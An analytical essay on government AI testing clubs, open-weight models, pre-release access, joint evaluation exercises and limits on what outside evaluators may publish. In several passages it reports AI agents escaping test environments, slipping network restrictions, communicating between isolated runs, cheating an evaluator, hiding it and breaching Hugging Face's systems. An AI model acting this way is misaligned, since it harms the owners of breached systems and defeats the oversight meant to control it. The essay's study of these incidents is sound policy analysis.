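By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the last three, which provide for joint research and evaluations before release.

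The most obvious benefit for privileged testers is early access. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, including some of models unavailable to the public. The United Kingdom also has pre-release access to some models. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer version. It found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had far exceeded the earlier trend in hacking ability. A government that learns this before release can start warning people while others are still planning for the old trend.

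Privileged testers can also ask for versions with system-level safeguards switched off, as CAISI did when it compared American models with GLM-5.2. But even CAISI tested the American models with their trained-in refusals intact, whereas anyone can remove such refusals from an open model.

The third benefit is secrecy. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the new agreements allow tests in classified environments. Testers there can presumably ask questions that they could not send to a company's ordinary servers, such as ones that reveal details of a weapon or a weakness in a military network. They can test open models in the same way without an agreement.

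In the summer of 2026, the White House added a voluntary review of advanced models. According to The Next Web, the review checked certain closed models for cyber risk and reportedly did not cover open ones. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls the programme secretive and says it apparently leaves out all open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that many American companies use. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies, and also doubts that the review is truly voluntary, since a company that refuses may face export controls.

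MacCarthy thinks exempting open-weight models from review makes no sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a test environment and altered another company's systems, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. As MacCarthy describes the rules, publishing the weights would exempt the newer model from review, even though Meta could no longer withdraw it if something went wrong. Burak Oktenli defends the exemption on the grounds that modified copies soon make any official test obsolete. That doesn't really answer MacCarthy's objection, because a review before release could at least persuade Meta to wait.

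Because of the exclusion, American reviewers get no early access to open models through this programme, so they start testing on release day with everyone else. A developer can still arrange early access privately, as Z.AI did with its security partners for GLM-5.3, but the United States cannot count on Chinese companies to offer it.

One American proposal is to make up for this with speed. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). CAISI took 22 days to finish its assessment of GLM-5.2. Three days might be enough to test standard jailbreaks and hijacking attacks, which the proposal mentions, but hardly enough to run repeated simulated attacks or train the model further. Any other government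 could run the same quick tests just as fast.

### The exclusive period

The time for which admitted testers stay ahead is a simple sum:

exclusive period = head start before release + capability lag.

If a developer lets CAISI test a closed model one month before release, and an open model reaches the same level four to eight months after that release, the exclusive period is five to nine months. The one month is an illustration, since there seems to be no published standard length for such testing. Outside evaluators had about a week with two of Anthropic's 2025 models, which would add little to the lag.

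A real case gives a similar result. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and GLM-5.2, which roughly matched it in hacking, followed 4.3 months later, on 16 June. If a government had tested Opus 4.6 a month before its release, it would have known about that level of ability 5.3 months before an outsider could examine it in a downloaded model. Both would also have needed time to run the tests.

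The testers' advantage is not equally large throughout the period:

| Stage | Admitted testers | Other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Before the closed model's release | Can test it, sometimes with safeguards off and in classified settings | Cannot test it |
| After its release, before an open model catches up | Keep any special access | Can buy ordinary access, with the filters on |
| After an open model catches up | Keep any special access to the closed model | Can fully test an open model of similar ability |

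Only the first stage shuts outsiders out completely. In the second, a ministry can pay to use the hosted model and see how it behaves, although some developers limit who may use their strongest models. ENISA, for example, needed months of negotiation to get Mythos 5. In the third, outsiders can study an open model of similar ability, but it may have different weaknesses and its own kinds of bad behaviour, so testing GLM-5.2, for example, is a poor way to find a backdoor in Opus 4.6.

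The sum also relies on past lags to predict future ones. Mythos Preview brought a jump in hacking ability in April 2026. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 three months later, its ExploitBench score was little more than half the score CAISI had recorded for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2's four-month lag was measured against Opus 4.6, which came before the jump. UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The exclusive period for those two models can be known only after it ends, and it will be longer than the summer figures suggest if open models take longer to repeat those gains.

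### Whether defenders can use the time

UK AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. UK AISI says this time is short. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to get the basics of security right and to use AI in their defence.

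Five to nine months may be enough time for some defenders but not for others. A company that makes a web browser can fix a flaw and update most users' copies within weeks. A hospital with old equipment may need years to replace it, if it can at all. SaferAI's Papadatos told The Next Web that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

Publishing a security fix can create a new danger, because an attacker can study the changed code to work out what was wrong. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had done this with Firefox, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and a victim had to click only once. In such cases, the risk depends on how long a published fix takes to reach users. Several months of exclusive access for selected testers does not help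 against an ability that a downloadable model already has.

Attacks may also become much cheaper once an open model catches up. Each attempt at a simulated network attack cost UK AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. It estimated a cost of $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4 Pro usually gets less far. Defenders might therefore face many more attacks than they prepared for.

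The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the warning shows governments no longer believe they can keep powerful hacking tools in friendly hands, and that open models have proved this belief correct. Measurements from that summer support a weaker claim. Open models had matched the closed models of the previous winter, which were already capable enough to help an attacker, but they had not matched Mythos Preview. Restricting access to Mythos could therefore still delay the spread of its capabilities.

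That time mostly helps defenders who have access or get a warning. A grid operator in a country with neither learns nothing from the exclusive period, and may first be able to test a model thoroughly on the day attackers can download it. Once released, open models help defenders too, but only after the months that others had to prepare. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, stresses this benefit, and his company used GLM-5.2 while responding to the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

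None of these estimates measures how long defenders have to prepare for biological attacks, and UK AISI warns against applying its results to anything other than hacking. The lag may also be the wrong measure, because the danger depends on what a model can do, not how far it trails another. According to Huxiu's account of the Center for a New American Security's report, DeepSeek-R1, an open model from January 2025, scored 38.6 per cent on a virology test on which people averaged 22.6 per cent. A test score does not prove that the model could help someone make a virus. But if an open model can already do that, it puts people at risk however far it trails closed models.

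### Models that are never released

The sum can't be calculated for a model that stays inside the company, because without a release date neither the head start nor the lag can be measured. Epoch AI leaves such models out of its comparison because they have too few public results, and it warns that this may understate the true gap. Its data include one example, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, listed as unreleased and without a score. CAISI's chart of the Chinese and American frontiers also covers only publicly released models.

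An open lag of four months thus means four months behind the models companies sell. The best open model could be much further behind the best model that exists. Open developers may also find it harder to catch up with an unreleased model. If they rely on distillation as heavily as the House report alleges, they need to collect answers from a stronger model, which they can't do if its developer hasn't released it.

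Testers may keep their advantage on these models indefinitely, but only if the developer gives them access. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, which does not show that it sees all of them. Other governments may not know that such a model exists, and if an open model caught up with it, they would have no published score to compare it with.

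## How the case for clubs and for the United Nations changes

Based on the figures from summer 2026, a government with early access can know about a level of ability roughly five to nine months before outsiders can download a model that has it. A club that offered only this access would still be worth joining, but each strong open release would make it slightly less valuable. Clubs also have other advantages, most of which don't depend on who can get the weights.

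### Five reasons for keeping the group small

Supporters of small venues give several reasons, usually one or two at a time. Open weights affect each of them differently.

| Reason for a club | Effect of open weights |
|---|---|
| Members can examine models that others can't | Weaker once an open model has caught up, unchanged for unreleased models |
| Members trust one another's results | Weaker, because anyone can repeat the test |
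| A few governments can act faster than many | Mostly unchanged |
| Members have the skilled staff | Unchanged or slightly stronger |
| Members can keep dangerous information among themselves | Weaker for published models (see "What can still be kept confidential") |

**Access.** Examples of governments acting on this reason are easier to find than written statements of it. The clearest are CAISI's agreements with five American developers, which remain just as valuable for any model the developer has not released.

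**Trust.** Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper wrote in The Wire China in June 2026 that researchers anywhere can check an open model, while a foreign government must either trust a closed one blindly or make special arrangements to check it. If the United Kingdom can test a model and Canada can't, Canada has to take the British result on trust, which is much easier between allies. If both can download the model, Canada needs only the British code to repeat the test. Governments still need trust to share other things, such as private test questions or details of unfixed flaws.

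Loke and Casper want the United States and China to start with a working group instead of a treaty, and they warn that there may be little time to shape norms on open models. Small groups can act quickly. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch. The General Assembly's scientific panel first met on 3 March 2026, more than six months after it was set up on 26 August 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Open weights let testers start without a developer's permission, but 193 member states would still have to agree on what to test and who should do it. The panel has moved faster since it began work, partly because its findings don't need UN approval.

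**Skill.** MacCarthy, who wants American reviews to cover open-weight models, and Schonander argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that each side should pair senior officials with technical experts, citing a 2024 Geneva meeting that stalled. Open weights make expertise more important, if anything, because the tester has to do everything the developer would otherwise do. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that acts by itself. A download doesn't include that software, so a tester has to build or borrow it.

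**Control of information.** GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* reports that in May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Officials working on such a protocol would have to discuss what the models can do and how thieves might get them, which is a good reason to limit the number of participants. But the protocol can't do much to keep terrorists from getting a model whose weights are already on Hugging Face.

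The US government also has a reason for taking part that is unrelated to testing. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists CAISI's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. Open weights don't weaken this reason, and the popularity of Chinese models probably makes it seem more urgent in Washington. It is the reason least likely to win over governments outside the club.

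### What the Network tested together

The International Network has run three joint exercises, and these are the best public evidence of what its members do for one another.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | Third exercise, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore (leaks and fraud), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |
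| Models | One open | Two open | Leaks and fraud: open and closed; cybersecurity: two open |
| Subject | School mathematics, reading, multilingual ability | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Whether agents leak information or help with fraud, and how well they hack |
| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9, in the leaks and fraud part |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for its pilot. The members knew that at least two of the three tests were too easy to reveal much about the model. They wanted to find out whether three institutes running the same test on the same model would get the same result.

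On word problems in school mathematics, the American institute scored the model at 96.4 per cent and Singapore's scored it at 89.9. All three institutes had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same examples. The experts exchanged code and records and reviewed the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how each program picked the final answer out of the text and how much the model could write before the program cut it off. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

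The reading test produced a bigger gap, and this time nobody had made a mistake. The score was F1, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The British institute got 73.3 per cent, Singapore got 77.5 and the United States got 82.7. The Americans had asked the model to reason first and had spent longer refining their instructions. The 9-point spread came entirely from the testers' choices. For comparison, GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 points on CAISI's public software test. The tests were different, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but a government should be wary of reading much into a gap of that size when a different institute has tested each model.

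The pilot also suggests that trust alone doesn't prevent disagreements over test results. The three institutes were on good terms and their experts met every week, but they disagreed about the school mathematics results until they looked at one another's code. Institutes that distrust each other could also settle such disagreements by sharing code.

Members of the Network used the February 2025 exercise to find out whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Nine members took part, and the United States is not listed among them. Australia drew on five outside groups, including a university institute and two security firms, so even a rich member had to look beyond its own civil service for people.

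UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third exercise, which tested agents and was then the largest. As before, the other nine members took part and the United States is not listed. In the part on leaks and fraud, the agents had about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools. France and Kenya wrote some of the tasks, and six members translated the material and graded the results in their own languages.

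The agents behaved safely in about 40 per cent of cases in English, slightly more often than in other languages overall, though less often for some risks. In their best languages, one agent behaved safely in 57 per cent of cases and the other in 35 per cent. The best results in the earlier exercise, which used conversations instead of tasks with tools, were around 99 per cent. The tests and models differed, so UK AISI treats the drop only as a hint that agents are harder to make safe.

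The members also tried using two other AI models as judges. These disagreed with human graders 23 and 28 per cent of the time and were usually too lenient, so a poorly funded institute can't save much money by letting models of that quality do the grading.

In the cybersecurity part, the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on public hacking tests. Each model had ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. But the models ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the records without running the models themselves, which is a sensible way to include members with fewer computers.

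### Whether members share their access

The first two exercises used only open models. The third used closed models in only one part, and UK AISI does not describe how the members got access to them. Ordinary paid accounts would have been enough. There is no sign that a member with pre-release access brought an unreleased model to the group.

The Network may have used open models in its exercises because members don't share their privileges, or because open models suited the work best. The Network says it wanted to improve its methods more than to learn about particular models, and improving methods is easier when everyone has an identical file. The exercises alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

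The EU belongs to the Network, but its cybersecurity agency still had to negotiate with Anthropic for months to get Mythos 5. This suggests that membership gives no right to other members' access, since the EU would presumably have used it. It is also unclear whether CAISI or UK AISI could share a closed model if they wanted to, because a company that lets one government test its model has not agreed to let nine others do so. The institutes may still exchange results in private, and the British and American ones probably do so more than most.

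So the access argument mainly supports agreements between a government and a company, or close cooperation between two institutes that both have such agreements. It is a much weaker argument for a ten-member network. Open weights do little to weaken the case for the Network, because its public work never depended on pooled access. Open weights may even have made that work possible, since Kenya and South Korea could study the same models as the United Kingdom.

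The third exercise wasted one advantage of open weights. UK AISI's account identifies the models only as A to F. If it had named the open-weight ones, a university in Brazil could have rerun the hacking tests and checked the result.

### A handbook for everyone else

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a best-practice document on automated evaluations, meaning tests that a program or another model can grade. The document is for outside evaluators, including those working for governments that don't belong to the Network.

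Much of the advice is about how testers can avoid misleading themselves. A tester should divide the questions into three separate groups: a handful, perhaps two to five, for trying things out; about 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting the instructions and settings until the model performs well; and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. The tester should not look at the last group until the adjusting is finished. Otherwise the instructions may be tailored to those questions, and the score may overstate the model's ability. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

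When testers run downloaded weights, coarse rounding, a software bug or a wrongly formatted prompt can make the model perform worse without producing an obvious error. The Network recommends comparing a small sample of results with published scores before starting the full test, much as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. It also wants testers to read the records of failed attempts, note every setting they tried and keep full logs.

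The document does not cover harder subjects such as how to build a new test, interpret the results, or test safeguards. It refers readers elsewhere for agents, so a simulated attack on a company network is mostly outside its scope. It also leaves out studies of whether a model helps people carry out a task, and a government would need such a study to judge the risk from biological weapons. The Network admits that it doesn't yet know which steps an evaluator with little money could safely skip.

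A ministry with two engineers and this handbook could avoid some expensive errors, but it still couldn't do the most important tests. The club therefore has an advantage in skill, though its members are sharing some of that skill and could share more by publishing similar guidance on agents.

Outsiders may notice that these are American methods. The document builds on a NIST draft, and NIST wrote in February that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. That doesn't make the advice worse, and splitting the questions into three groups is good practice in China too. But a Chinese institute might prefer to adopt the same rule from a body in which China has a say.

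### What a universal body could do with the same files

The easiest thing for a UN body to add to testing is more languages. In the 2024 pilot, Llama did better in English than in any of the 13 other languages, and much better than in Yoruba or Swahili. Members suggested that native speakers could help make such tests fairer. Kenya can help the Network with Swahili, but Nigeria, where most Yoruba speakers live, is not a member. AI models support only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. The UN Panel wants more investment in datasets and tests that reflect the rest.

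With an open model, universities in Ibadan, Cusco and Dhaka could test the same file in Yoruba, Quechua and Bengali. A UN body would only have to organise the work and keep the grading consistent. AI judges did poorly in the Network's third exercise, which suggests that people would have to do much of the grading. A body open to every country can find the right people more easily than one with ten members.

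The UN could also help laboratories develop common testing methods. It could repeat the 2024 pilot with a wider group of laboratories, say one each in China, the United States, India, Brazil and Kenya. They would agree on a model, publish its digital fingerprint, and write down the test and settings in advance. Each would run the test alone. They would then exchange code and logs, look for mistakes, and publish their scores before and after corrections. They could not do this with the most sensitive version of a closed American model, because American companies are unlikely to switch off their filters for a Chinese state laboratory.

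Such an exercise would give rivals results they could check for themselves. Both governments already do part of this work. CAISI tests Chinese models, and Loke and Casper report that a leading think tank with ties to the Chinese government evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. A UN body could compare two such sets of results and find out why they differ. This would suit the Panel, since its job is to document agreement and disagreement, and it wouldn't need its own server.

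The politics would be harder than the engineering. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that scientific bodies of this kind need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and decline if they lose the balance. Repeatable tests would help with credibility but not with choosing what to test. If the first UN exercise looked for Chinese propaganda in DeepSeek, or for American bias in gpt-oss, one of the two largest AI powers would object before anyone had run a test.

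Clubs do not need to close. The UN Panel argues that no single organisation or country sees enough AI incidents to spot every new pattern. On that reasoning, a UN platform complements the other venues, because national institutes would still collect most of the evidence and the UN would combine it. A Brookings (2026) account of talks in Geneva likewise concludes that reducing the risks will take bilateral and global efforts at the same time.

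### A UN brief on models nobody could download

Open weights help little when the worrying model is closed, as the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September 2026, is about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

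In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model it used only internally, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the second model involved. The Panel could not run the research model and based its brief on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's outside investigation, and wider research.

METR's investigation was narrow, since its three investigators had only six days and could not query the main model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) reproduces their statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. That gives some reassurance about what OpenAI removed from the report, but not about what the investigators had no time to look for. The UN brief followed about three weeks after METR's findings, so the Panel can work quickly when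 someone else has collected the evidence.

According to the brief, more capable systems can be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do, and stopping these agents doesn't prove that people could stop stronger ones. The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes no recommendations, but describes methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders.

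The AI researchers Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel misread the case. They say OpenAI gave its system a fixed goal and removed the legitimate ways to reach it, so anyone should have expected the result. In their view, a company failed at security and oversight, and ordinary legal liability is reason enough to act. They also object to how the Panel's brief treats the agents' written reasoning. The Panel states that words such as "goal" and "try" are only shorthand for behaviour, but then describes agents as having "willingly" taken a risk for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues hold that the agents' written reasoning shows only what was a plausible continuation of their input and training.

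The two sides agree on more of the facts than their argument suggests. In its own press release, the Panel calls neglected cybersecurity basics the immediate lesson of the incident, and the break-in happened whatever the agents' notes mean. The two sides still disagree about whether training gave the agents goals of their own, and without access to the main model they have to argue from records that other people selected. If the model had been open, a sceptic could have put it in a similar environment with a legitimate way to succeed and seen whether it still cheated. A researcher could have altered its internal activations to test whether the written reasoning influenced its actions.

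The incident is thus good evidence that privileged access is valuable, but weaker evidence for clubs of states. The only outsiders known to have investigated on OpenAI's premises came from private organisations, at the company's invitation. A universal body working with open models could not have done that investigation, and as far as outsiders can tell, no club of states took part in it.

### Where governments stand

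The United States has been hostile to the UN's role from the start. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the country opposed the effort at the Security Council on 24 September 2025, the day before the Global Dialogue's launch. The United States founded the International Network but openly uses it to advance American interests, and has pursued its most important AI talks directly with China.

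China favours both the UN and openness. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, less than two weeks after the Geneva dialogue, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), an opinion piece in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, contrasts this openness with an American approach in which an elite controls AI. It describes Chinese weights as helping countries in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia adapt AI to their own languages. A commentary from Fudan University presents the UN platform as a more stable and representative place for discussion, especially for the global South.

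Both positions suit the governments that hold them. The strongest closed models are American, and the United States already has agreements to test them. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and China has no seat in the Network. If more countries test and use open models and discuss the results at the UN, China gains influence there without having to open anything its companies have kept closed. This doesn't make the Chinese argument wrong, because a Kenyan institute can download Kimi K3.1 Pro whatever Beijing's motives are.

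Both governments' policies on open models are less consistent than their speeches. Loke and Casper point out that the US AI Action Plan endorses open models as part of American innovation, and that China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to look harder for security flaws. The Geneva meeting did not bring the two governments closer (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that a bitter dispute over Kimi K3 and other Chinese open models broke out in the American AI industry soon afterwards.

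Countries without leading AI companies have different worries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the Geneva dialogue as concerned with a widening gap between the two superpowers and everyone else, because advanced chips and computing power are concentrated in the United States and China. Open weights narrow only part of that gap, since they give a developing country a model to examine and adapt but do not provide chips.

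A small state can also gain influence inside a club. Singapore has helped lead all three of the Network's exercises. Its minister Josephine Teo described its position as that of a small state at a summit session in February 2026 (Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). Helping shape the testing methods seems a sensible policy for a country that has skilled testers but can't compel foreign developers to act.

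Governments are also starting to agree on the worst risks, but they have not settled where to discuss them. According to the GCSP article, Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks, and the EU and India have issued guidance.

### Whether the United States and China should begin with open models

Loke and Casper propose that the two powers start with open-weight models because these are the easiest to verify. Neither side would have to let the other into its companies. They suggest a working group of policy and technical experts, advised by leading developers, that meets regularly to compare concerns and methods. If the meetings went well, the group could write shared standards for high-risk open models and later discuss limits on the most dangerous abilities of closed models.

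The timing looked good when Loke and Casper wrote. Presidents Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May and signalled interest in "guardrails" for AI. American media reported that the agenda included misuse of open-source tools by terrorists and other non-state groups, though neither government confirmed this. Loke and Casper also think a disaster caused by an open model would hurt both countries, because a public backlash could harm each country's developers.

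MacCarthy and Schonander would leave open-source policy, export controls and access to American models out of the talks. They want a modest exchange of technical practices on topics such as cyber threats, weapons and unreliable systems, without formal negotiations. Both proposals would allow American and Chinese experts to compare their test results on Kimi K3, since that requires no negotiation. They conflict over a joint standard for deciding which models are too dangerous to publish, because such a standard would be open-source policy.

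That conflict bears on the best argument for keeping small groups, which is that open weights make clubs more necessary. On this view, the only effective time to act is before release, because nobody can withdraw a published model or watch how people use it, and only a few governments have any influence over the companies that decide. Hall argues that the spread of powerful open models exposes the limits of safety measures that rely on developers keeping control. The files are also hard to contain after release. Loke and Casper note that China blocks Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies' models account for 41 per cent of the downloads there.

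The argument is right about prevention, but it doesn't support the clubs that exist. The Chinese and American governments have the most influence over the next powerful open release, and only one of them is in the Network. The United Kingdom, Japan and Canada can together test Kimi K3.1 Pro very well, but they are in no position to ask Moonshot to delay a release. A club useful for prevention would be small and include China, though even that might not be enough. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar abilities. A deal between two governments would face the same difficulty as more countries learn to build strong models.

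Once a model is released, the argument favours the United Nations instead of a small group. Attackers can use the model against a hospital in Lagos as easily as one in London, and a small group can't patch everyone's computers. Hall reports that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model after the break-in because the commercial American models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Defenders in countries outside every club may have to do the same, and they will need to know what the model can do and how reliable it is.

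This leads to a division of labour. The countries that build the models are best placed to discuss a release in advance, small groups of skilled institutes can run the hardest tests, and a universal body can help other countries check and use the results. The arrangement is weakest when information has to pass from one group to another. If the United States and China agreed privately that a coming open model was dangerous but failed to stop it, every other government would be exposed on release day and would have had to rely on those two for a warning.

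## What can still be kept confidential

Testers who find a danger in a model have to decide how much to make public. If the model is closed, the developer can restrict what invited testers publish and may be able to fix the problem first. A developer that has published the weights can usually do neither, so it is hard to hide that an open model is dangerous. But open weights barely affect trade secrets, and they make test questions easier to protect.

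| Confidential matter | Example | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's trade secrets | How the company trained the model | Invited testers may learn them, but have to leave them out of their reports | Testers who only download the model never learn them |
| Test questions and methods | CAISI's private programming test | The questions usually pass through the developer's servers | Testers can keep the questions on their own machines |
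| Findings that a model has a dangerous capability | The model can attack a small company's network | Invited testers publish under the developer's terms | Anyone able to run the test can publish the result |
| Specific ways to misuse the model | A prompt that gets around refusals | The developer can block it after a private warning | Nobody can repair the copies that attackers already have |

A piece of information can belong to more than one kind. If a new training method made a model much better at hacking, the method would be both a trade secret and good evidence of how dangerous the next model might be. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites a person who knew of past dealings with the companies and said that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions.

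### What developers get in return for access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything that bears on safety. Some of it could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic instead shows this information to outside evaluators, who then publish evidence and conclusions. In October 2026 it gave six employees of METR, the evaluation organisation, much the same access as its own staff have.

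*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can make METR redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

A company with the right to redact a report can remove a great deal. Anthropic could cut anything that was not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers about this, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

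The report's main finding was that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. A British House of Commons committee asked for the full report so that it could see the evidence. In a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf because the missing material could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

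The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. He argued that commercial sensitivity might be a reason not to publish the report but didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

The United Kingdom has one of the best testing institutes in the world and coordinates the International Network, but its parliament could not see this evidence. Even a strong institute may have no findings to redact, because a developer can refuse to let it test a model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

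Redactions are not always this heavy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR said that none of them had removed anything important to its conclusions, except in the cases the report points out. Redaction rights also haven't stopped METR from publicly disagreeing with a company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

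On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, says that the assessors publish independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a report published after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of the promise by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

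OpenAI also kept the right to remove any non-public information from the report of the six-day outside inquiry into its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, according to Goyal and colleagues. They add that California's law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law covers only a narrow class of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and only when they happen outside an evaluation. The investigators had no legal right of access, so OpenAI had considerable power to set the terms of the inquiry.

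### The fight over publication rights

In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), the companies kept seeking that control until at least 5 October, and by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

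Both companies dispute parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that the evaluators it already knows choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it doesn't want to approve whole reports. It usually takes out secret details, and evaluators may tell readers if the cuts were large.

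The companies fear that an evaluator who works in their offices could carry secrets to a rival. One proposal would therefore stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but fewer people could then compare two companies' safety work from the inside.

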